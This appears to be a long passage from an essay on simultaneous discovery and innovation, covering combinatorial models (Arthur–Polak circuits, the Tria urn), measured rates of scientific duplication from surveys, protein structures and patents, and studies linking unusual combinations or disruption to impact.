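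Most of their experiments began with a single component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and gives 0 only when both are 1. Sending the same signal to both inputs makes a NOT circuit, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Putting a NOT after a NAND gives AND. At each step the program randomly chose up to 12 components and randomly wired them together. It then compared the result with a list of useful functions, which Arthur and Polak called needs, ranging from NOT to adding two eight-digit binary numbers. If a new circuit came closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit, or did the same job with less circuitry, the program kept it and could then use it as a single component.

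Within 250,000 steps, runs of this experiment had produced circuits for adding four-digit binary numbers, along with several other complicated functions. Blind search could hardly have done so. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns, and with m outputs it has 2ᵐ possible answers to each, so the number of possible functions is

(2ᵐ) raised to the power 2ⁿ.

There are 16 possible logic functions with two inputs and one output, and AND is one of them. There are 65,536 with as many inputs and outputs as a full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. The count is about 281 trillion for a circuit that adds two-digit binary numbers, and more than 10¹⁷⁷,⁵⁵⁴ for one that adds eight-digit binary numbers.

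The program's progress depended on which intermediate needs were on its list. Arthur and Polak cut the list down to the ones they thought useful for addition: NOT, implication (which gives 0 only when its first input is 1 and its second is 0), OR, exclusive OR (which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1), the full adder, and adders for numbers of one to eight digits. With this short list, an eight-digit adder appeared within 64,000 steps, whereas with a more general list some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach even a four-digit one. When they removed the full adder from the short list, the program did not find a two-digit adder in a million steps.

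When the list of needs included a full adder, the program sometimes found the two-digit adder first. Circuits that only partly worked as full adders had survived because they came closer to that need than anything else, and they turned out to be useful parts. So the program did not have to complete the intermediate invention, but the invention had to be listed as a need for partial versions to be kept. The program did worse when the intermediate needs were replaced with arbitrary functions of the same size, and it often failed to reach arbitrary functions set as final goals. It did best when complicated goals repeated the pattern of simpler ones, the way adding long numbers repeats the addition of one column.

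There are historical parallels. Mine owners paid for Newcomen's heavy engines long before anyone could run a steamboat at a profit, and aircraft designers used the backward calculation long before anyone trained a large neural network with it. But Arthur and Polak chose their stepping stones knowing where they led, while the mine owners were not working toward Fulton's steamboat. The program could also measure a circuit's error by comparing its output with the correct table. A scientist with a partial theory has no such table, and other people ignored Matthew and Werbos even though their theories were much more complete than that.

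Different runs produced circuits in different orders, and no single run produced all of them. In some runs implication came before NOT, although NOT is simpler, and was used in many later circuits until simpler parts replaced it. These runs come close to replaying history with the same starting materials and the same needs. Their variety fits Simonton's chance model better than the idea that discoveries must happen once the conditions for them exist. Two runs could also meet the same need with different wiring, much as de Laval and Parsons built different steam turbines.

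### An urn that gains new colours

Arthur and Polak showed that useful parts can accumulate, but their model has no formula for how fast new things appear. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, provided one by adapting an old model from probability theory, in which somebody draws coloured balls from an urn. The urn holds what is possible, and the record of draws is what has actually happened. The rule is:

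1. Draw a ball at random, write down its colour and put it back.
2. Add ρ more balls of the same colour, so that familiar things become more likely to recur.
3. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a colour that the urn has never held.

The third instruction represents the expanding adjacent possible. A small example that can be worked by hand starts with one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1, so a colour's first appearance adds two new colours. One possible sequence of draws is as follows.

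| Draw | Colour | Balls in the urn afterwards | Colours not yet drawn | Chance that the next draw is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, for the first time | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 2 | Red again | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | Yellow, for the first time | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| 4 | Orange, for the first time | 17 | 6 | 35% |

Yellow entered the urn after the first draw, and orange only after yellow had been drawn. Orange could not be drawn at the start, just as ethanol could not be made in the vessel before water had formed.

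After t draws that have turned up D different colours, an urn that began with N₀ balls holds N₀ + νD colours still to come, among N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt balls. The chance that the next draw is new is the first number divided by the second. Tria and colleagues derive the long-run growth from this ratio. When ν is smaller than ρ, the ρt term comes to dominate the denominator, so D grows at a rate close to (ν/ρ) × (D/t), and the solution is

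D ∝ t^(ν/ρ).

In the hand example the exponent is ½, so in the long run four times as many draws produce about twice as many colours. When ν is larger than ρ, new colours keep appearing at a steady rate of (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1) per draw, which is one draw in two when ν = 3 and ρ = 1. When ν and ρ are equal, the number of colours, D, grows like t divided by its logarithm. An earlier urn by the mathematician Fred Hoppe also admitted new colours, but a new colour did not bring in others. According to *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017), the number of colours in Hoppe's urn grows only like the logarithm of t, so going from a thousand draws to a million doubles it. In the hand example, the same increase multiplies the number of colours by about 32.

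Tria and colleagues compared the formula with four large records of things people do.

| Record | What counts as new | Size | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English books from Project Gutenberg | A word's first appearance | 280 million words | 0.45 |
| Last.fm, a music website | A user's first hearing of a song or an artist | 19 million plays | 0.68 for songs, 0.56 for artists |
| Wikipedia | A contributor's first edit of a page | All edits up to March 2012 | 0.77 |
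| del.icio.us, a website for sharing bookmarks | A label's first use, by anyone or by a given user | 140 million labels | 0.78 |

With an exponent of 0.45, ten times as much text contains almost three times as many different words. With an exponent of 0.78, ten times as many labels include about six times as many different labels.

The fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because ν/ρ can be adjusted to match the data. Tria and colleagues had a more direct test. If one new thing leads to another, related new things should come in bursts, and they did. Plays of songs by the same artist were much more clustered in time than in a randomly shuffled copy of the listening data. The simple urn could not produce this, so they built a second version that favours colours related to the one just drawn, and it captured some of the main features of the clustering. Tria and colleagues suggest that album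 lengths explain part of the pattern, since people also play albums from beginning to end. That part would come from albums that already existed, rather than from one discovery making another possible.

Most of these novelties are also new only to one person. Dickens already knew the words that first appear halfway through *David Copperfield*, and a contributor's first edit of a Wikipedia page counts as a novelty even if hundreds of others have edited it. Tria and colleagues argue that personal novelties and real innovations follow the same dynamics, because brand-new labels and pages showed the same statistics. That would make the urn a fair description of how a reader works through an existing literature. Applying it to how a field gets its first theory of evolution is a much longer extrapolation. Tria and colleagues leave recombination itself in what they call a "black box", since the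 urn's rule adds new colours without combining old ones.

### When two searchers would meet

None of these models can predict multiples as it stands, because none includes separate searchers who might find the same thing. Weitzman's model has one economy, Arthur and Polak's has one program, and the urn model has one sequence of draws, even when the data come from a thousand listeners. Adding searchers to Weitzman's pairs takes only a little arithmetic, but the result fits poorly with the usual interpretation of multiples.

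Suppose ten people each test 50 random pairs out of the 4,950 possible among 100 ideas, and recognise any good pair they test. Each person has about a 1 per cent chance of testing any particular good pair. Of the good pairs that anyone finds, between 4 and 5 per cent are found by more than one person. With 1,000 ideas and the same effort, the figure falls to about 0.045 per cent. If discoverers combined ideas at random, having more ideas to combine would make multiple discoveries rarer. The multiple discoveries on record are therefore evidence that discoverers did not combine ideas at random.

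Suppose instead that the ten researchers independently judge the same 200 of the 4,950 pairs to be promising. Each tests 50 of those, and so has a one in four chance of testing any particular one. About 80 per cent of their discoveries are now multiples, although the ingredients and the number of tests are the same as before. Merton's "attention" accounts for most of the multiples, and the other 4,750 pairs stay untested whether or not they are any good.

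Concentrating the search also shortens the time between duplicate discoveries. A person who tests 50 pairs a year needs four years to test the 200 promising pairs and 99 years to test all 4,950. The times at which ten searchers reach a given pair divide that period into eleven intervals of equal average length, so the expected gap between the first and second person to reach it is about four months in the narrow search and nine years in the wide one. Nine years gives the first finder ample time to publish, which would make the second discovery one of Merton's forestalled multiples.

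A usable model would also need searchers who start with different stocks of ingredients, as Darwin and Wallace did, and new ingredients that arrive from outside. Weitzman's testing step leaves some room for outside ingredients, since Edison learned something about each material by trying it, but the ideas he tried were all in the stock already. The model would need a rule for how news travels and a way for searchers to misjudge a good pair, sometimes all in the same way, as with step units. It would also need a criterion for when two findings count as the same, which is easy to set for adders but hard for energy conservation.

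The most important quantity would be how narrowly searchers concentrate. For an average of one finder per discovery, close to what fitted Merton's and Simonton's lists, the ten searchers would have to aim their 500 tests at roughly 500 of the 4,950 pairs. Papers and patents show which combinations people made, but seldom which ones they considered and dropped.

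## How often discoveries are duplicated, and which come late

Since the 1960s, researchers have questioned scientists, searched archives of finished work and counted patent office disputes to try to measure how often discoveries are duplicated, which lists of simultaneous discoveries cannot show. Their estimates range from 0.02 per cent to about 8 per cent. Fields differ, but most of the spread comes from differences in what each researcher counted as a duplicate.

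### What scientists report

In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. *Competition in Science* (1974), his account of the results, reports that more than 60 per cent said another scientist had beaten them to publishing a discovery at least once. Clancy gives the share as 63 per cent and notes that only 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten between start and finish would be about 2.5 per cent.

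The two figures are hard to reconcile. If scientists have a 2.5 per cent chance of being beaten on each project, they need about 39 projects to have a 63 per cent chance of being beaten at least once, and many of Hagstrom's respondents can't have finished that many. The 2.5 per cent figure may be too low, since scientists who learn that they have been beaten often drop the project and no longer think of it as current. The 63 per cent figure may be too high, because each respondent decided what counted as the same discovery.

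Rivalry has probably grown since then. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, compared Hagstrom's answers with a smaller survey from 1998. The share of scientists at least slightly worried that someone else would reach a result first rose from 64 to 74 per cent, and among experimental biologists from 63 to 81 per cent. The share of biologists who would not discuss their current work freely with everyone in their area also rose, from 55 per cent in 1966 to 87 per cent in 1998. Such secrecy makes it harder for two groups to notice that they are doing the same work.

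### A field with a nearly complete record

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by passing X-rays through protein crystals. Two teams that solve the same protein have plainly made the same discovery, which is rarely so clear in other fields. Journals require researchers to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months after the deposit.

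Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. They counted two teams as racing if the second had deposited its structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's became public, so the second could not have copied the first. In one race, teams at Irvine in California and Leiden in the Netherlands deposited structures of the same enzyme complex a week apart in the spring of 2013. Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine's structure came out two months before Leiden's and appeared in *Science*.

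Between 1999 and 2017 there were 1,611 races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 deposited structures, or just under 5 per cent. The chance that a rival would scoop a given deposit before its release was 2.9 per cent. But many deposits were follow-up studies of proteins whose structures had already been published, and those could hardly have been races. The archive sorts its proteins into about 30,000 groups of similar ones. With 1,611 races, roughly one group in nineteen would have begun with a race, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same years.

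If about 5 per cent of discoveries have more than one finder, the Poisson model implies an average of only about 0.1 finders for each possible discovery. The averages that fitted Merton's and Simonton's lists were ten times as high. With an average of 0.1, about 90 per cent of possible discoveries go unfound in the period, and the chance that someone else would also have found a typical discovery is under 10 per cent.

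These figures leave out most of Merton's forestalled multiples, because they include only rivals who had finished. Hill and Stein counted some of the others. Among projects with the necessary dates, they found 979 scoops in which the losing team had already deposited its structure and 1,778 in which it had collected its X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure. Teams that gave up after losing do not appear in the data, so even this count is incomplete.

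Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to guess the chance that a rival would scoop a promising project between submission and publication. The average guess was 27 per cent, about nine times the true figure. Even in a subsample of races for papers in the most prominent journals, which is closer to the survey's scenario, the chance was 8.1 per cent. Hill and Stein allow that the biologists may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind. If they did not, rivals in this field are much rarer than the scientists believe, which counts against Merton's inference from their haste and secrecy.

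### New words, paired papers and patents

The other studies come from Clancy's review. Painter and colleagues (2020) studied evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary theory to health and disease. They compiled the technical words in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones from 2007 to 2011. Of the 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year.

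Most of these words came from other fields, so this study comes closest to counting recombinations directly. The same authors sometimes published two papers with the same new word, so Clancy suggests the true figure is closer to 2 to 3 per cent. Both figures are far below the 80 per cent from the earlier calculation, in which ten researchers all searched the same short list of promising pairs. Researchers in this field must have borrowed from many different places.

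Michaël Bikard (2020) looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, as people do when two papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. The paired papers had similar texts and close dates, and journals had often printed them back to back. That is about four pairs for every 10,000 papers, but most papers could not have qualified, because the method requires that each paper be cited several times and that the two be cited together at least three times in articles with readable full text.

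Clancy argues that the rate must be well below 3 per cent if at least one paper in a hundred could have qualified. But one paper in a hundred is 293,000 papers, and 10,927 pairs among them is a rate of 3.7 per cent. If one in ten could have qualified, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent.

Both the lowest and the highest estimates of how often inventions are duplicated come from patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the period that would have led to those decisions, and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent. This leaves out inventors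 who saw a rival's patent and never applied, and those whose applications the office refused without an interference.

Clancy therefore also uses patent rejections to estimate how often inventions are duplicated. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of a sample of patents from 1999 to 2007 when rejecting later applications as not new. Many such applicants narrow their claims and eventually get a patent. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of the rejections ended the application, which puts the share of patents reinvented over a decade at about 8 per cent. That figure could be too high, because some of those applicants may have copied, or too low, because other inventors may have searched the records first and not applied.

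| Evidence | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom's survey | Someone has already published the respondent's current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% for a whole project |
| Hill and Stein | A rival's structure comes out between deposit and release | 2.9% of deposits |
| Painter and colleagues | Two papers introduce the same lasting new word in one year | 5.6% of such words |
| Bikard | Later papers keep citing two papers side by side | 0.04% of all papers, more among those that could qualify |
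| Patent interferences | The patent office rules between two inventors | 0.02% of patents |
| Rejected applications | An existing patent defeats a later application | At most about 8% in ten years |

### How long a dropped idea would wait

Clancy uses the rates of 2 to 3 per cent to estimate whether someone else would discover an idea that a researcher had abandoned. Suppose a project takes a year and the chance of someone else publishing it during that year is 2 per cent. If the chance stays the same in later years, the idea has a 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, chance of remaining undiscovered for twenty years. With a yearly chance of 3 per cent, the figure is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. So a typical abandoned idea would probably still be undiscovered two decades later. If projects take two years, the chance of remaining undiscovered rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

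For proteins, this calculation treats a chance measured over a few months as a yearly one. The 2.9 per cent is the chance of being scooped between deposit and release. If that gap lasts four months, the yearly chance is 1 − 0.971³, or 8.5 per cent, and only 17 per cent of dropped structures would remain unfound after twenty years. Counting scoops before deposit as well raises the total to about 2.8 times the number between deposit and release, so roughly 8 per cent of projects are scooped during the two years or so between data collection and release. That is about 4 per cent a year, which would leave 43 per cent unfound after twenty years. This second calculation omits teams that gave up, so the share unfound for proteins is probably between 17 and 43 per cent, below Clancy's range. But structural biologists choose from known proteins and share a method, so most fields are probably less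 crowded.

Clancy also doubts that the yearly chance of rediscovery stays constant. It could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects. The average can also fall without any single idea becoming harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. Suppose that half of all dropped ideas have a 5 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, and the other half 0.5 per cent. After twenty years, 63 per cent are still unfound, which is within Clancy's range. After a century, 31 per cent are still unfound, compared with only 6 per cent if every idea had the average chance of 2.75 per cent. Rates measured over a few months or years are therefore very weak evidence of how many ideas would go unfound for generations.

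### Ideas that people expect to matter

Duplication rates also differ between important ideas and minor ones, which an average doesn't show. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as how many papers others had written about the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of this estimate were 4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, more likely to be in a race than structures at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster and did less careful work. Hill and Stein also described imaginary projects to scientists in several fields, who expected more competition for the ones that sounded more promising.

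Clancy reports similar signs elsewhere. Hagstrom's most cited respondents were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, and valuable patents were more likely to block later applications. As an illustration, Clancy supposes that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, which leaves 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, of such ideas unfound after twenty years. Raising a yearly chance of 2.5 per cent by 60 per cent gives 4 per cent, which would leave 44 per cent unfound. The most sought-after ideas may well reach 10 per cent or more, since the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group.

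All these measures of importance depend on what a field already values. Someone could predict citations to a protein from earlier papers because researchers had already decided that the protein mattered. Calculus was important in this sense, since mathematicians of the 1660s already wanted such a method. But a paradigm-level idea can change which questions seem worth asking, and then the field's current interests would not lead researchers to look for it. Clancy's higher rate may not apply to such ideas, even though they matter more than a single protein.

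### Communities cut off from each other

In the rare cases when scientific communities are cut off from each other, we can see what each finds without the other publishing first. The First World War divided scientists into two camps. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), whose work Clancy reviews, found that enemy journals arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. They also compared paper titles and found that, before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. The similarity then declined every year until the war ended, and did not fully recover afterwards.

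Clancy infers that the two sides pursued different research instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. The war itself could have caused much of this, since governments on each side set scientists to work on their own shortages and weapons. Similar titles also indicate shared subjects, not necessarily shared discoveries. And four years is a short test, because even with a 10 per cent yearly chance of rediscovery, two-thirds of one side's discoveries would still have been unknown to the other when the period ended.

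The Cold War limited contact between Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012) describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematicians in Moscow, including the young Vladimir Arnold, in subjects that American mathematicians pursued far less. When contact improved around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, even after asking everyone in America who might know. Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers then rose sharply. Yet neither the number of American mathematics papers nor the citations to them changed much, which would be surprising if American mathematicians had just gained access to decades of unknown results.

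Clancy offers two explanations. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or both sides may have found them independently. There are some impressive cases of independent discovery. Leonid Kantorovich in Leningrad developed linear programming, a method for making the best use of limited resources, in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it again in the United States in 1947. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin in America and Kolmogorov in Moscow each thought of measuring the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 each proved that a fast method for any one of a large family of hard computing problems would give a fast method for all of them.

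These ideas founded or reshaped whole fields, and the gaps between discoveries were eight years or less. But people remember these cases because both sides succeeded. Estimating a rate would require starting from one side's discoveries and checking whether the other side made them too. Clancy suggests doing this with the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never left the country. The two communities also shared a literature until the 1930s, including Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of what a machine can compute, on which the last two examples depend.

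Over a much longer separation, one discovery seems not to have been duplicated. Greek thinkers had concluded by the fourth century BC that the Earth is a sphere. Aristotle cited its curved shadow on the Moon during eclipses and the way the visible stars change as a traveller goes north or south. Chinese astronomers kept excellent records of eclipses, but most historians think the idea gained a following in China only after Jesuit missionaries brought it there around 1600. Some scholars disagree because an early Chinese text compares the Earth to the yolk of an egg.

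The Chinese astronomers knew that a vertical pole casts a longer noon shadow further north, but they assumed the Earth was flat and used the difference in shadow length to calculate the height of the Sun. Eratosthenes assumed the Earth was round and used the same kind of difference to calculate its size. For well over a thousand years, the shared assumption of a flat Earth seems to have kept Chinese astronomers from discovering that it is round, much as the use of step units kept early neural network researchers from discovering backpropagation for a decade or two.

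### Mendel

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, in the journal of a natural history society in Brünn, now Brno. The society sent the journal to more than a hundred libraries and institutions. Mendel also wrote at length to Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist, who encouraged him to work on hawkweeds. Hawkweeds often produce seed without fertilisation, so they did not show the ratios he had found in peas. Hardly anyone cited Mendel's paper before de Vries, Correns and Tschermak published similar results in 1900.

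The 34-year wait for the rediscovery of Mendel's work is not surprising, since an idea with a 2 to 3 per cent chance of rediscovery each year has a 36 to 50 per cent chance of going unfound for that long. A constant rate makes it much harder to explain why several people then rediscovered the work in the same year. If the yearly chance was 3 per cent, the chance of two or more further finders in the same year as the first would be about one in 2,000. Without Tschermak, whose rediscovery is doubtful, only one further finder is needed, but the chance of that would still be only 3 per cent.

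The publication dates exaggerated the coincidence, because Correns hurried into print when he saw de Vries's paper. But both men had been crossing plants in the 1890s, so the chance of rediscovery had probably risen well before 1900. By then, microscopists had described chromosomes and how dividing cells share them out, and August Weismann had argued that parents pass on heredity only through the germ cells, in separate units. This work gave botanists a reason to count types of offspring and to see the ratio as a sign of something physical. 1866 is therefore a poor date from which to measure the delay, because some of the knowledge that made Mendel's result intelligible to others did not yet exist.

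Darwin got a result similar to Mendel's. He crossed ordinary snapdragons with a variety that bears unusual, symmetrical flowers, and reported in 1868 that the second generation contained 88 ordinary plants, 37 of the unusual kind and two in between. Mendel's three-to-one ratio would have given about 95 and 32, so Darwin's numbers are well within the range of chance. He described the result as a return to a grandparent's form and did not treat the ratio as important. Any careful gardener could have done the experiment, but recognizing that the proportions mattered was apparently harder.

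### Parts without a finder

Some inventions came long after their parts were available. In 1816 the Paris doctor René Laennec made the first stethoscope by rolling some paper into a tube. He put one end to a patient's chest and heard her heart more clearly than he could with his ear alone. Paper had been common in Europe for centuries, and doctors since antiquity had sometimes listened to the chest directly.

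Laennec's advantage was probably the question he was asking. Doctors who thought of illness as a disturbance of the whole body had little use for a faint noise in one lung. But doctors in the Paris hospitals had begun to compare what they observed in living patients with what they found in the same patients' bodies after death, so a sound could point to a particular kind of damage. If so, the last ingredient was this practice of comparison, which began only shortly before Laennec and would not appear in a list of materials.

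A recent case had a different obstacle, lack of attention. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual reality company Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in mid-2008, but "nobody was paying attention to that". Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2.3 billion. Gwern quotes Luckey's remark in *Timing Technology*, which also describes a long history of failures. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, and pioneers repeatedly tried to build it before screens and computing power were good enough.

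Luckey has a motive to blame the gap on other people's inattention, but Gwern's history makes that explanation believable. Repeated failure drives searchers away, and can do so just before the parts become good enough. The chance of a discovery can then fall while the parts improve, which is impossible if the rate of discovery is assumed constant. Gwern concludes that forecasters are often right about what will happen but wrong about when, so he recommends keeping research varied and returning to old failures from time to time.

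### Discoveries that nobody else was near

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the usual candidate for a great discovery that nobody else was near. Einstein had worked since 1907 from the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time. He lectured on the unfinished theory in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, with David Hilbert in the audience. Hilbert arrived at the final equations within days of Einstein that November, so the discovery may look like a multiple, but Hilbert was competing only to finish a theory that Einstein had already laid out.

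Barbara McClintock is another candidate. In the 1940s she concluded from maize crosses that some genetic elements move from place to place on chromosomes. Most geneticists thought genes had fixed positions, and few took up her idea. About twenty years later, in the late 1960s, researchers studying mutations in bacteria found mobile elements by other means. She won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

It is very hard to verify whether anyone else would have made a discovery. If a field accepts a discovery quickly, publication prevents any rivals from making it independently, and the quick acceptance may be a sign that the field was ready and that rivals existed. If the field ignores the discovery, other people can still make it independently, as they did with Mendel's and McClintock's, but it then becomes a multiple. Until that happens, most specialists may consider it a mistake. The length of a discoverer's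 lead is therefore easier to establish than whether the discovery was a true singleton, and usually only for discoveries that other people ignored.

A long lead does not always mean a large influence. Mendel was 34 years ahead, but so few people used his paper that genetics might have begun at about the same time without him. Einstein's general relativity did change what physicists worked on, so nobody can say how long his lead was. Guesses at how much later someone else would have found it range from about a decade to more than half a century. From the 1950s, physicists derived his equations again by treating gravity as a force carried by particles, as they had done for electromagnetism. This was a second route to the theory, but those who took it already knew which equations they were looking for.

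## Whether breakthroughs are unusual combinations, 2013 to 2026

Other people could have found general relativity more easily if it was an arrangement of existing parts. Step 3 of the argument is that breakthroughs in general are such arrangements, and Weitzman's model of growth assumes the same. Since 2013, researchers have studied the records of tens of millions of papers and patents to see whether the important ones combine things that people seldom combine.

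### Journals that appear together

A paper's references give a rough idea of what its authors put together. Uzzi (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, working with three co-authors, recorded which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. Large journals often appear together just because they are large. The group therefore also shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received, and counted the pairs again. Each pair then gets the score

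z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

If two journals appear together 150 times, and shuffling gives an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair scores 5. If they appear together only 60 times, it scores −4. A pair is conventional if its score is above zero and atypical if it is below. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

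A paper with 20 references can have 190 pairs, so Uzzi summarised each paper with two numbers, using the median score to measure how conventional the typical pair was and the 10th percentile to check for unusual pairs. In the 1990s half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and fewer than 3 per cent had one below zero. About 41 per cent had a 10th percentile below zero.

Uzzi called a paper a hit if its citations over eight years put it in the top 5 per cent. Of the papers with a very conventional main body and some unusual pairs, 9.11 per cent were hits. The rate was 5.82 per cent for papers with only the conventional body, 5.33 per cent for papers with only the unusual pairs, and 2.05 per cent for papers with neither.

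Only 6.7 per cent of papers had the favoured mixture, and they account for about 12 per cent of the hits. Papers with a conventional body and no unusual pairs made up 44 per cent of the total and supplied about half of the hits. These figures weaken the common interpretation of the result, that important work comes from unusual combinations. Hits are also much more common than breakthroughs, since 5 per cent of 17.9 million papers is almost 900,000.

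References are also an imperfect record of thought. Uzzi remarks that scientists may deliberately present their work as conventional, as Darwin did when he opened *On the Origin of Species* with the familiar subject of breeding.

### Old codes in new patents

Patents allow a finer count, because examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. The US patent office has about 161,000 codes. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) used these codes to study patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Of these patents, 77 per cent carry at least two codes. About 60 per cent of new patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had. That share has barely changed in two centuries, whereas few new codes have appeared since about 1870.

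Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. They have better evidence that the combinations are new than that the technologies are old. When the patent office creates a technology code, examiners also apply it to every earlier patent that fits, so a code created in 1990 can first appear on a patent from 1880. Counted this way, about nine-tenths of today's codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century. That leaves very few new technologies for the century of the transistor, antibiotics and genetic engineering, which is hard to explain unless the codes are too broad to pick them out.

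Youn and colleagues estimate that inventors choosing at random would pick the same combination twice about once in 10,000 tries, so the 40 per cent of patents that repeat a combination show how narrowly inventors search. They did not test whether new combinations make better patents, but they mention one undisputed breakthrough, the patent on the technique for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. It carries 24 codes, 20 of them from the same broad class.

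### Contents, contexts and outsiders

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, separated what a paper is about from where its ideas come from. They called a paper's keywords its contents and the journals it cites its contexts. Their data covered nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents.

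They built a model that learns from past combinations which ones to expect next year. It gives each keyword or journal a popularity and a set of weights, adding up to 1, across hidden groups that turn out to resemble scientific fields. The expected frequency of a combination is

(sum over groups of the product of the items' weights) × (product of their popularities).

Suppose there are two groups. Keyword A has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, B has 0.8 and 0.2, and C has 0.1 and 0.9. The first bracket is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for A with B, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for A with C. If all three keywords are equally popular, the model predicts that A and B will appear together about four times as often as A and C. Shi and Evans count less probable combinations as more surprising.

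A hit here is a paper among the 10 per cent most cited of its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and papers with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Papers with both were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them were hits. Papers whose authors had moved furthest from their usual fields to address a new audience were 3.5 times as likely to be hits, a stronger effect than mixed teams or varied careers had. This fits the history of backpropagation, where outsiders dropped the specialists' step units.

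But the data include only papers that journals accepted. If editors hold an outsider's odd idea to a higher standard, the odd papers that get published will be unusually good. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on this scepticism.

By contrast, papers that won a Nobel Prize in medicine had surprising contents, but their contexts were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans think that prize-givers undervalue work that crosses the boundaries of their field. Another possible explanation is that the greatest advances tend to come from people working with their own field's literature. The citation data cannot separate the two explanations.

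The model treats a paper as an unordered collection of keywords, so it would hardly distinguish Blyth from Darwin, who drew opposite conclusions from the same struggle for existence. A new concept also has no keyword until others take it up. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, which forecasts links between pairs of concepts, acknowledges this problem with its own list, which includes only concepts that occur at least nine times. It also notes that a pair often cannot represent an opportunity that involves several concepts.

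### Replacing an older idea

In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue that a breakthrough replaces an established idea by doing the same job better. They reject the view that breakthroughs come mainly from broad combination. Their main example is Turing's 1936 paper on computation. All seven of its references are to mainstream mathematics and logic, including Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof, so it is conventional by the journal-pair measure. Yet it replaced a framework of symbols and axioms with one of machines and procedures.

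To measure replacement they used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. Let a be the number that cite the new paper without its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Then

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, D is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. If the new paper had also cited a very famous work, raising the last group from 20 to 1,920, D would be 40/2,000, or 0.02, which is still about the threshold for the top 5 per cent of papers.

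Li and colleagues first looked at papers that scientists consider breakthroughs. They took the ten papers that 20 scientists had most often named as disruptive, and nine that the editors of *Nature* had chosen for the journal's 150th anniversary. All 19 entries have positive disruption scores, and the ten from the interviews average 0.58. The interviewers had asked for papers that departed significantly from earlier work, which is close to what the index measures, so those ten are a less independent test of the index than the *Nature* list.

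They then compared novelty and disruption across 41 million papers from 1965 onwards. Their novelty score is Uzzi's 10th percentile with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a more atypical paper. More novel papers were less disruptive in every broad field, period and team size. Among highly cited papers, the disruptive ones were also close in topic to their most-cited reference, while the novel ones were further from it.

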